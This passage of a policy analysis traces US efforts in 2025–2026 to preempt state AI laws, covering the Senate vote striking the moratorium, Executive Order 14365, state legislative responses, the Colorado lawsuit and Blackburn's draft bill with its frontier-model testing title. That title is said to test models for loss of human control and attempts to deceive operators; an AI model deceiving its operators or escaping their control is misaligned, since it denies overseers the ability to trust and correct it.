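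Cruz withdrew the compromise before the vote. He said that it would have "passed easily" if the other side had not backed out, and blamed China, Democratic politicians and "radical left-wing groups" for its failure. He did not mention the Republican governors. He then suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted, because many of his colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter. Blackburn asked for a roll call. After four in the morning on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. Cruz voted to strike it, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote against.

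The margin therefore greatly overstates how many senators opposed preemption. Chuck Grassley of Iowa had said days earlier that he was leaning toward supporting the moratorium, and Lummis had said that she preferred it to leaving the matter to the states. Both voted to strike it. Once the provision was certain to lose, Republicans had nothing to gain by voting to keep it and risked conflict with their governors. The Senate's actual division was probably close to even, and on Monday morning Cruz seems to have had enough votes to keep the provision.

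Alvarez, writing for the Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, also rejects the idea that nearly every senator was against it. She attributes the defeat to bad drafting and the changes needed to fit the moratorium into a budget bill. Budget rules explain the awkward link to broadband grants, and the rush to finish by 4 July left no time to repair the text. But the burden condition was a choice about how much state law to spare, and better drafting would not have satisfied the governors.

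The moratorium also faced an obstacle in the House, which had passed the bill by a single vote in May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had voted for it without knowing that it contained the moratorium, and said she would vote against any version that still did.

Trump signed the bill on 4 July without the moratorium. Joseph Hoefer, who lobbies on AI, told Axios (2025) that by walking away from Cruz, Blackburn had "frozen whatever momentum was left" for the Kids Online Safety Act, which she had said should come before a moratorium. The act would have to get past Cruz's committee. Blackburn said she remained committed to working with Cruz on it, and in 2026 she drafted her own bill, which paired federal rules with preemption.

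## The defence bill, the executive order and the states' response, November 2025 to spring 2026

When Blackburn abandoned her deal with Cruz in June, she said Congress should pass federal protections before it blocked state ones. Congress had passed none of the bills she named by November 2025, when House Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws. They wanted to do so through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, which often carries unrelated measures because Congress nearly always passes it. Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, disclosed the plan on 17 November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). President Trump endorsed it the next evening, writing "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill".

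### Reported exemptions, but no text

House leaders never released a text of the preemption provision. Neither chamber's version of the defense bill had contained preemption, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Last minute AI law preemption may sneak into the NDAA*, so the provision would have entered during the final negotiations. Its exemptions are known from press reports, many based on unnamed sources.

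Those reports describe several competing ideas. Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025) mentions a limited form of preemption and a proposal that mirrored the language of California's new frontier-model law. Politico reported that leaders might combine preemption with federal rules on children's online safety, according to Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025). A TechCrunch story, reprinted by Business Ghana as *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*, described talks about letting states keep authority over children's safety and transparency. Ars Technica's *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* adds that some Republicans wanted to spare laws on child protection and fraud.

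An exemption for transparency would have been a large concession, because California's SB 53 works mainly by making developers publish and report information. It would also have defeated much of the provision's purpose, since White House AI adviser David Sacks and Scalise wanted it to stave off regulation in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Child safety was easier to exempt, and three of the reports mention it.

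Using the defense bill for preemption created further obstacles. Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said unrelated measures go into the defense bill only when the "four corners of the committees of jurisdiction" agree, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. The phrase usually means the chair and the senior minority member of the responsible committee in each chamber. For AI, two of those four were Frank Pallone and Maria Cantwell, who had led the Democratic opposition to the moratorium. Unlike the budget bill, the defense bill also needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could block it. Senators Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts urged their colleagues to do so if it contained a moratorium.

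Republicans on the defense committees also had doubts. Rob Wittman of Virginia said he did not want to replace state laws without a "really thoughtful framework", according to Government Technology's *White House Continues Push for AI Regulations Ban*. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said in the same story that he could have considered a federal standard that preempted the states, but that this plan required states to do nothing until Congress worked out what it wanted. Dozens of House Democrats made a similar complaint in a letter of 26 November published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025). They defended Tennessee's ELVIS Act and California's SB 53 together, and noted that Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and that OpenAI and Meta had spoken well of it. One signer, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, co-authored the Great American AI Act seven months later.

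On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said the same day that the White House was still looking for something that would preserve states' rights, but that both sides were "kind of dug in".

Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blames the failure on the lack of a meaningful federal standard, which united child-safety groups, Trump's populist supporters, AI safety advocates and the left in opposition. That fits what Wittman and Schatz said. But some circulating drafts included narrow federal standards, and a longer list of exemptions would not have met Rogers's objection either. The leaders had about two weeks to persuade people who had spent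 the summer fighting the same idea.

### The order of 11 December

The White House had drafted an executive order as an alternative, which leaked on 19 November. Republicans in Congress persuaded Trump to hold it back while they looked for a bill to which they could attach preemption. Once the defense bill was no longer an option, the order was "back in play", Axios reported in *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December.

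A president cannot override state law by signing an order, so the executive order relies on lawsuits, federal money and the existing powers of federal agencies. Congress can override state law, and Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Government Technology that nobody seriously disputes that power.

In the executive order, Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The order defines that policy as keeping the United States dominant in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful.

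The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include any law that requires AI models to "alter their truthful outputs", as Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination does, according to the order. It also had to include any law that may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution. Frontier-model laws mostly impose disclosure duties, so this second criterion could cover them, but only if those duties are unconstitutional. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a federal disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state rules on AI outputs.

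States on the list would also lose their share of the "non-deployment" money in BEAD, the broadband program that Cruz had tried to use in June. This is the money left after a state has paid for its networks, and states hoped to spend it on things like digital skills and workforce training. About $21 billion was potentially at stake nationally. Drew Garner of the Benton Institute for Broadband & Society told Government Technology that he saw nothing in the BEAD statute that allowed the administration to impose such a condition, and the order applies the penalty only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Other agencies were to consider withholding discretionary grants unless a state with a conflicting AI law signed a binding agreement not to enforce it while it received the money. The Senate had removed a similar condition from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

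### Section 8(b)

The order's last substantive section tells two White House advisers to draft a recommendation for legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws. Subsection (b) bars them from proposing to preempt "otherwise lawful State AI laws relating to":

- child safety protections;
- AI compute and data center infrastructure, "other than generally applicable permitting reforms";
- state governments' own procurement and use of AI;
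- "other topics as shall be determined".

The leaked draft had no such list. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, noticed the addition in *Well, At Least the Anti-States’ Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*.

As worded, 8(b) limits only the recommendation to Congress. The sections on the task force, the Commerce list and the broadband money have no exemptions. Commerce could therefore list a state's chatbot law, and cost the state its broadband money, without breaching 8(b), even though the White House could not ask Congress to preempt the same law. The words "otherwise lawful" also leave the administration free to call a child-safety law unconstitutional. The order does not specify who determines the "other topics". A state could not sue to enforce the order, because section 9 gives no one a right to enforce it against the federal government.

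Pfefferkorn accepted that the child-safety exemption in section 8(b) formally applies only to the recommendation, but expected officials to treat it as policy throughout the order. Most state laws on AI-made child abuse images punish the people who make or share them, so they barely affect the companies the order is meant to help. Suing a state over child protection would also be politically disastrous. And a small staff would have many state laws to deal with, so 8(b) gave them a convenient way to decide which to leave alone. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI … What Does it Mean?* took the stricter view that the exemption applies only to section 8, and asked supporters to write to the attorney general and the commerce secretary.

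The center read the text correctly, but Pfefferkorn was predicting conduct, and the prediction held up fairly well for eight months. The White House said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026). That promise covers more subjects than section 8(b) but is not in the order.

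The administration also opposed a Minnesota ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The state enacted the ban in May 2026, after 197 legislators had voted for it and one against. Elon Musk's company xAI, whose Grok chatbot had produced large numbers of sexualized images, sued in July, days before the ban took effect. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the Justice Department filed a statement on 18 August that cited the December order. It objected that Minnesota's definition of intimate parts was broader than the federal one, so the ban would cover an AI-made picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool.

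The department took no position on whether the judge should block the law, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. In September the judge refused to block it, partly because xAI had waited so long to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Minnesota's ban protects adults as well as children, so the department could say it was not opposing a child-safety law. Still, the ban also prevents fake nudes of children, and 8(b) did not keep the department out of the case.

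Section 8(b) does not name likeness or election deepfakes, though likeness had been on the Blackburn–Cruz list less than six months earlier. The order's opening section calls for a national framework to ensure that "copyrights are respected", but a singer's right to control the use of her voice is not a copyright. Unless someone added likeness as one of the "other topics", the White House was free to recommend preempting the ELVIS Act.

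Election laws were in an even weaker position. Most require labels on AI-altered advertisements, and compelled disclosure is the kind of rule the Commerce Department was told to look for. It is debatable whether a campaign that buys a deepfake advertisement counts as a "deployer" of AI. But courts have since blocked two states' election-deepfake laws on free-speech grounds, so the administration would have had an argument against such laws.

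### What happened in the statehouses

The Justice Department created its task force on 9 January, within the deadline, but the other agencies were slow to carry out the order. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that by June, more than three months after its deadline, the Commerce Department had published neither its list nor the broadband conditions. The FCC could not start until the list appeared, and the FTC had also missed its deadline. State legislators therefore did not know throughout the spring session which laws would cost their states money.

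Some states still held back on AI legislation. Virginia legislators did so partly because of the threat to broadband funding, according to *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. In Missouri, a broad AI liability bill met resistance because the state might lose $900 million. Frontier-model bills in Utah, Florida and Nebraska stalled or were amended after federal pressure, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*.

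Tennessee offers the clearest evidence. State senator Ken Yager, a Republican, had a bill that regulated both frontier models and companion chatbots, and on 24 March he presented it to a committee as a way to protect children. Two weeks later, after the White House intervened, he supported an amendment that removed the part on frontier models, while the chatbot part went forward. Both parts had the same sponsor and were considered in the same session, so their different outcomes most likely reflect what the White House objected to. MultiState concluded that legislators were turning to chatbot bills as a safer path because the order exempts child safety. States thus read 8(b) as a guide to what Washington would tolerate, as Pfefferkorn had predicted.

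Elsewhere, frontier-model legislation went ahead. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December, after Trump issued the order. Illinois legislators passed their bill almost unanimously in the spring. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." Legislators across the country introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans sponsored some of them.

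Party explains much of this pattern. Utah, Florida, Nebraska, Tennessee and Missouri all have Republican governors and legislatures, and MultiState lists direct pressure on Republican allies as a separate tactic from the order. A call from the White House matters more to a Republican committee chair than to a Democratic one. Virginia is the exception. Democrats controlled its legislature, so it is better evidence that the money mattered, though by mid-June the White House had given no sign of carrying out its threat to withhold money from any state.

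Some of the bills might have failed even without federal pressure. Most bills fail, and before the order governors had already vetoed or derailed broad AI bills, including California's SB 1047, because they thought the bills were too hard on the industry. The Associated Press found legislators returning in 2026 with narrower proposals. A frontier-model bill is also harder to pass in a state with no large AI developer, particularly now that California requires the same companies to publish their safety plans.

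The exemption for child safety probably did little to start the chatbot bills. Several teenagers had died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots, and their parents were suing or testifying. Colorado, Connecticut and Oregon, all run by Democrats with little reason to seek the White House's approval, passed chatbot laws in the same season as Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska. The exemption mattered more in Republican states that were considering both chatbot and frontier-model rules, where legislators could drop the frontier-model rules and still have a chatbot law to show voters.

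### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's law was the only state AI law that the December order singled out. The legislature passed it in 2024 as the country's first comprehensive statute on algorithmic discrimination. It covered AI systems that help make decisions in areas such as hiring, lending, medical care and housing. The state had already postponed its effective date from February to 30 June 2026.

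On 9 April xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, arguing that an AI model is a form of protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026). The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, claiming that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it makes companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between races and sexes while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. This was apparently the first time since the executive order that the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal government intervenes in case seeking to invalidate Colorado AI law*.

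Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked it. Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, counts this as the task force's first victory. The department's announcement did not mention the task force, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Because the state had already agreed to pause enforcement, the block is weak evidence that the federal argument would have won a contested case.

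In May Colorado's legislature repealed the act and replaced it with SB 26-189, a narrower law on transparency in automated decisions that takes effect in January 2027. The lawsuit surely added urgency, since the old law was weeks from taking effect, but industry had been pressing Colorado since 2024, and efforts to amend or delay the act were already under way when xAI sued. In July the administration issued a proposal against state AI laws that specifically mentioned the repealed Colorado act (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

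The equal protection claim is relevant to laws on discrimination but has little bearing on laws about cloned voices or catastrophic risk. If courts accepted xAI's claim that a model is protected speech, however, states could find it harder to regulate AI models on almost any subject. An exemption written by Congress would not help them, because Congress cannot override the First Amendment.

Lawsuits are a slow way to remove state laws because each one deals with a single statute. In Colorado the government also relied on a private company to bring the case, and Hall doubted that the government would have standing, the right to bring a case, if it sued alone. By then the White House had already turned back to Congress. On 20 March it sent Congress the recommendation that section 8 called for.

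## Federal child-safety and likeness rules offered in exchange, March to summer 2026

Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill on 18 March 2026, and the White House published its recommendations to Congress two days later. Both proposed passing federal protections together with preemption, which was close to what Blackburn had asked for the year before.

Earlier proposals combined a broad ban on state AI laws with a list of exceptions. The new ones relied more on *federal substitutes*, rules that Congress would enact on a subject while preempting state rules on it. Under the 2025 moratorium, a singer who lost the protection of Tennessee's ELVIS Act would have had no AI-specific protection in its place. A substitute would give her a federal claim. Its value to her would depend on whether it was as strong as the state claim and whether Tennessee could still add to it.

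Offering federal rules in place of state protections can also win votes for preemption. Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would require online platforms to take reasonable care that their design does not harm minors. The Senate passed it in July 2024 in a package of children's bills, but it died in the House because Republican leaders opposed it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump and GOP lawmakers push for new national AI legislation*. PYMNTS, citing the Washington Post, reported that White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios spent a week with House Republican leaders planning how to put preemption into an online safety package without attracting too much opposition. They discussed adding the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorized AI copies of people's voices and faces, to win Blackburn's support.

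### What the White House asked Congress to spare

The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) is three pages of recommendations with no statutory text. It asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", but to leave the states three kinds of authority:

- their traditional power to apply "laws of general applicability" to AI companies and the people who use AI, "including particular laws to protect children" and laws against fraud and other harm to consumers;
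- zoning laws that determine where AI infrastructure goes;
- rules on a state's own use of AI, for example in policing and public schools.

The White House also said that states should not be allowed to regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". It said they should not unduly burden people's use of AI for anything that would be lawful without AI, or penalize AI developers when someone else uses a model to break the law.

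The ban on regulating development is aimed at laws like California's SB 53. Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, distinguished between two parts of that law. The requirement that developers publish and follow a safety framework is the likelier target because it covers how they build models. The requirement to report safety incidents might survive because it is more about models in use.

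The White House proposed no comparable federal rules to replace state rules on catastrophic risk. It asked Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and make plans for "potential concerns". It also asked Congress not to create any new federal body to write AI rules. That technical capacity would be useful, but it would not require developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or submit to audits.

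The White House suggested a substitute for state likeness laws, a federal framework against unauthorized digital replicas with exceptions for parody, satire and news reporting. The wording is tentative. Kraus noted that only two of the document's recommendations, both on creators' rights, are worded as things Congress "should consider" rather than "should" do. The document does not list state likeness laws among those to be spared, and it does not mention election deepfakes.

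### "Generally applicable laws protecting children"

One of the recommendations on children is that Congress should not stop states from enforcing their "generally applicable laws protecting children, such as prohibitions on child sexual abuse material", including when AI generated the material.

The framework's child-safety exemption is narrower than the one in section 8(b) of the December 2025 order, which told the advisers not to propose preempting "otherwise lawful State AI laws" on child safety. The framework instead spares general child-protection laws that also apply to AI. On that reading, as Kraus pointed out, child-safety laws written specifically for AI could be preempted, which would somewhat conflict with the order that called for the framework.

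The newest laws would be most at risk. Alabama's ban on computer-made abuse images, which never mentions AI, would be safe. California's ban names AI, so its status would be less clear, although the White House's example suggests it meant to protect such bans. Texas's law making it a felony to use a child's image to train an AI system regulates AI development, which the White House wants to bar states from regulating at all. Companion-chatbot laws such as California's SB 243 single out AI by definition and would be hard to defend as general laws.

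A chatbot company could also cite the White House's principle that states should not burden activities that would be lawful without AI. It could argue that a state should not make chatbots remind users every three hours that they are not human, because human pen pals have no similar duty. Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, indicated in response to a New York bill on chatbots that practice professions without a license that the principle would apply to state laws "banning particular verticals", meaning whole lines of business. Nevada and Illinois already have laws against unlicensed AI therapy, and Kraus noted that neither state gives a chatbot a way to get a license.

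The text better fits the narrow reading, which spares child-safety laws only if they are generally applicable. The word "including" places "particular laws to protect children" among the laws of general applicability, just as "such as" did in the Blackburn–Cruz deal. The White House may still have meant to spare child-safety laws as a subject, since "particular" is an odd word for laws that apply generally. The framework is only advice and binds nobody, but a bill that copied the phrase would have the same problem.

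The White House proposed federal rules for children in exchange for preemption. Congress would require AI services likely to attract minors to check users' ages, though a parent's confirmation could be enough. The services would also have to give parents control over privacy and screen time, and add features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. But the White House warned Congress against "open-ended liability", and California's SB 243 lets injured people sue. A federal substitute on these terms would probably cover much of what SB 243 covers, but without the right to sue. NetChoice, a technology trade association, had already quoted the warning in opposing an AI bill in Tennessee.

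House Speaker Mike Johnson and Cruz supported the framework. Maria Cantwell, who had led the opposition in 2025, said it "identifies key areas to address", which was mild praise but more favorable than anything she had said about the moratorium.

### Blackburn's draft and the states

Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) has 17 titles and 291 pages. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* reports that much of it comes from earlier bills, including KOSA and the NO FAKES Act. IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* quotes a statement in which Blackburn presented the draft as an alternative to "AI amnesty".

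The draft has no clause that preempts state AI laws in general, although its full title refers to eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". Section 1701, headed "Preemption", is a savings clause, which provides that nothing in the act preempts "any generally applicable law, such as a body of common law", including a law "that may address artificial intelligence". Some of this wording comes from the Blackburn–Cruz deal of 2025, but the draft omits the "undue or disproportionate burden" test that caused that deal to collapse. The clause applies "notwithstanding any other provision" of the act, so it overrides the narrower preemption clauses in individual titles.

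Title IV, which contains KOSA, would displace a state law only where the two conflict, and section 441 would let any state enact a law with "greater protection to minors". That would settle most of the doubts about the White House's wording, because section 441 applies whether or not a state law mentions AI.

Title V, the GUARD Act, would regulate chatbots more strictly than any of the state reminder rules. Every chatbot user would need an account and proof of age, such as a government ID. Companies would have to bar minors from AI companions, and all chatbots would have to disclose every 30 minutes that they are not human. The title would not preempt any state law "at least as protective" of chatbot users.

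That comparison could be difficult. California's SB 243 protects minors less than the GUARD Act in some ways, since it lets them use companion chatbots and requires a reminder only every three hours. But it also requires a protocol for users in crisis and lets injured people sue, and the GUARD Act does neither. A judge would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or provision by provision. The risk to California's law would still be small, because the GUARD Act has no clause preempting weaker state laws and a company could obey both by following the stricter rule each time.

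Title VII would let people, states and the federal government sue AI developers over defective products, and would displace state law only where the two conflict. Title III would repeal Section 230, which blocks many state claims against websites. Someone whose face appears in a fake advertisement could then sue the platform under any state law that allows it, not only in states where courts treat likeness rights as intellectual property.

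Title VI would apply to frontier models, meaning AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would test each system, partly in secret, for dangers such as loss of human control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries and attempts to deceive its operators. Within 360 days it would have to recommend permanent federal oversight, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

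This is much more demanding than anything in the White House framework, but a developer can comply with the ban on deployment simply by taking part and supplying what the department asks for. The draft sets no pass mark, so a company could still release a model even if the department reported that it was dangerous.

Title VI has no provision on state law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are not generally applicable, so section 1701 would not protect them, but no other clause would preempt them. A company could both publish a safety plan in California and send its model to the Department of Energy for testing, so a court would have little reason to find a conflict.

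An earlier outline of the bill, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, which Senator Blackburn's office issued in December 2025, had a section on catastrophic risk modeled closely on the state laws. It would have required large developers to write plans for managing that risk, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. In exchange, Congress would have preempted state rules on the same subject. The March draft has neither the federal duties nor the preemption, and the new summary that Blackburn's office published under the same title does not explain the change.

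The March version is better for a state with a frontier-model law, which keeps its law and gains a federal testing program, but worse for a company that wants one national rule. This may be one reason the White House, whose framework would have taken regulation of AI development away from the states, did not adopt Blackburn's bill. In April she told Mitchell (2026) that her bill was "the vehicle that is set to travel forward at committee", but by June she was negotiating a smaller package.

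### The NO FAKES Act's preemption clause

Title XII, the NO FAKES Act, would preempt more state law than any other part of the draft. It would give everyone a federal right over digital replicas, meaning highly realistic computer-made versions of their voice or appearance. People could sue anyone who distributes an unauthorized replica or a tool designed mainly to copy specifically identified people. The right would last for ten years after a person's death, and heirs who kept using it could renew it for up to seventy.

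The preemption clause displaces state claims that protect a person's voice and likeness against digital replicas "in an expressive work". It then spares three groups of claims:

- claims over digital replicas under state statutes or common law "in existence" the day before the federal act becomes law;
- claims under state statutes "specifically regulating" replicas that are sexually explicit or "election-related", whatever the date of the statute;
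- claims against distributors of tools capable of making replicas, again under state law in existence the day before.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act dates from 2024, before the clause's cut-off date, so the clause spares both its ban on unauthorized copying and its separate provision on tools. The Act's criminal penalty also survives, because the clause preempts only a "cause of action", meaning a ground for a lawsuit. The exemption for tools is in one way broader than the new federal rule. It covers products merely "capable of" making replicas, while the federal claim requires a product designed mainly to copy particular people.

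State laws enacted after the cut-off date would not qualify for the exemption. Hawaii, for example, enacted its law against unauthorized deepfakes in advertisements in July 2026. If Congress had passed the NO FAKES Act that spring, Hawaii's law would have missed the cut-off and survived only if an advertisement is not an "expressive work", a term that the title does not define.

It is also unclear whether a state could expand an older law. The words "in existence" may describe the state's statute, in which case Tennessee could amend the ELVIS Act later and the amendments would be spared too. Or they may describe the ground for suing, in which case any new claim would be preempted. Vermont's credit-reporting exemption, written in 1996, avoided this ambiguity by covering the state's law "as in effect" on a particular day. A state could get around the date by passing a likeness law that covers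 copying by any technology and calling it generally applicable, since section 1701 overrides the rest of the act. A company would argue that this reading leaves the preemption clause with almost nothing to preempt, and a judge might well agree.

The exemption for election deepfakes has no cut-off date, so states could keep passing new laws on them indefinitely. No earlier AI preemption text had named election deepfakes. Most of the proposals deny protection to laws that single out AI, but this exemption covers only statutes that deal specifically with digital replicas. A law like Washington's, which lets a candidate sue over an unlabeled deepfake, would qualify. The preemption clause probably would not cover penalties that a state elections regulator imposes for a missing label, because they do not protect anyone's rights in their own voice or face. Like any exemption, this one would not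 protect a state law from a free-speech challenge.

The March draft has considerably wider exemptions than the December outline, which would "largely preempt state laws addressing digital replicas".

### The offer of June 2026

The law firm Proskauer observed after the March releases that sweeping preemption would be hard to enact, while narrower measures on children, deepfakes and digital replicas had clearer support in both parties. Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) reported on 8 June that the White House was negotiating with Blackburn to preempt some state AI laws in exchange for its support for her priorities. Her spokesperson listed these as the Senate version of KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification requirements.

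The negotiators had published no text of Blackburn's package, so everything known about it comes from press reports and statements. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reported that the preemption would last three years. That figure is doubtful because Axios, whose story Stan cites, gives three years only for the separate House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and no duration for Blackburn's package.

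The age verification part was apparently the App Store Accountability Act, which would make app stores check every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads anything.

Blackburn's spokesperson, Audrey Cook, said the plan was not "blanket preemption of all laws regulating AI or child safety" and would keep states from legislating only on "the same subject matter addressed in the package", according to *White House's new push to block state AI* (2026). Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* interpreted this to mean that the package would preempt a state AI law only if both covered the same area, and called the approach narrower than the 2025 moratorium.

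*Subject-matter preemption* is narrower in that it leaves most subjects alone, but on the subjects it covers, it can displace more state law than the clauses in Blackburn's March draft. Section 441 would have let a state protect minors more strictly than federal law does. If states may not legislate on the same subject at all, federal law displaces stricter state laws as well as weaker ones.

The package would have reversed the usual outcome of preemption because it covered children's safety, likeness and age checks, largely the subjects that earlier proposals had tried to spare. State laws on children's online safety would have been the most exposed. Frontier-model laws, anti-discrimination laws and most election rules would have been safe because the package did not address them, so an AI developer that mainly wanted to escape SB 53 would have gained very little.

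How much state law would be preempted also depends on how broadly a court defines KOSA's subject. KOSA regulates how platforms design features that minors use. A state chatbot law would survive if the subject is "the duty of care of social media platforms", but would be preempted if it is "children's safety online". Cook's statement does not settle this, and only a published text could.

The White House seems to have discussed broader preemption than Cook described. Mitchell (2026), in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*, reported that officials, including Kratsios, took child-safety groups through five points at a meeting. According to people familiar with the meeting, the points covered preempting state laws that conflicted with KOSA or the app store bill. They also covered preempting state versions of the GUARD Act and all state social media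 protections for children, such as age verification and parental consent. A White House official said the meeting was preliminary and the administration had no position on the proposals.

The federal GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, was in Blackburn's March draft but not in the June package as reported, and child-safety groups were still lobbying to add it. On the terms presented at the meeting, states would have lost their power to ban these products for minors without getting a federal ban in return. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told Mitchell that the broad approach generally has this fault, because "you're going to preempt far more than what you protect". He wanted any preemption limited to what the federal law protects.

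### Objections from several directions

Some child-safety advocates distrusted the offer because Meta had reportedly stopped opposing the package. Meta's apparent reasons were the preemption and the app store bill, which could shift some responsibility for children's safety from Meta to Apple and Google. One advocate who had worked on KOSA told Mitchell that a version Meta could accept was probably not one they would want. This inference rests on Meta's motives rather than the package's text, but it fits the terms, because a social media company has far more to gain from the end of state children's laws than an AI model developer does.

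Free-speech groups objected to the federal rules themselves, according to Stan. Loesel (2026), in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, written for the free-market James Madison Institute, gives the fullest version of the argument. Loesel wants Congress to preempt state AI laws but thinks the price too high:

- KOSA's standard of reasonable care is so vague that platforms would hide lawful posts to be safe, and the Federal Trade Commission could use it against speech that the government dislikes.
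- The app store bill treats a weather app and a Bible app like a gambling app, so adults would have to prove who they are to reach harmless content.
- The NO FAKES Act would lead platforms to delete first and ask questions later.

Supporters of KOSA respond that its duty concerns design features, not posts. That is convincing for something like endless scroll, but less so for recommendation algorithms, because changing what a platform recommends changes which speech people see. On the app store bill, 83 percent of respondents supported age checks in app stores in a poll commissioned by the American Principles Project, which favors such rules, though popular support doesn't answer a constitutional objection.

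Loesel is right about the incentive NO FAKES creates, even though the March draft exempts news, satire, parody and documentaries. The draft also imposes a penalty of at least $25,000 for a knowingly false takedown notice and does not require platforms to search for replicas. But a platform that ignores a valid notice could owe up to $750,000 for a single work if it has not made a good-faith effort to comply. And the draft protects a platform that restores a deleted post only if the person who posted it files a federal lawsuit within 14 days, which few people would do over a joke video.

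Constitutional challenges also pose a risk to the states, which could not fill the gap if a court struck down a federal rule but left the preemption in force. Loesel expects courts to reject the GUARD Act's age checks, as they have rejected similar laws. Blackburn's March draft included a standard severability clause, which keeps the rest of an act in force when a court invalidates one part. The same clause in a final package could have kept preemption in force after a court struck down the federal rule, unless Congress made each preemption clause depend on the federal rule that justified it.

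In *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, urged Congress to handle the three subjects separately. Loesel agreed that each bill should succeed or fail on its own merits. Separate bills are a better way to make law, but they are harder to pass. The package existed because neither side could win alone. Preemption on its own had failed in the budget bill and the defense bill, and KOSA had been stuck since the House let it die in 2024.

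In March, House Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, a bill to protect state authority, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Their disagreements with Republicans over the children's package included preemption, the Republican emphasis on parental controls, and the loss of privacy from age checks, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*. Blackburn could answer the complaint about parental controls better than House Republicans, because her version of KOSA puts the duty on companies. She had no equivalent answer on age checks, which were part of her own package.

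### Stalled talks and a House vote

By late June the deal was in trouble. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that the House and Senate remained far apart, that children's advocates were uncomfortable with preempting state laws, and that factions in the White House disagreed about how much state law to preempt. The House Energy and Commerce Committee had just released the KIDS Act, a package whose version of KOSA dropped the duty of care. Blackburn replied that without the duty, technology companies would keep "putting profit before the safety of our children", and said the White House had signaled support for the duty.

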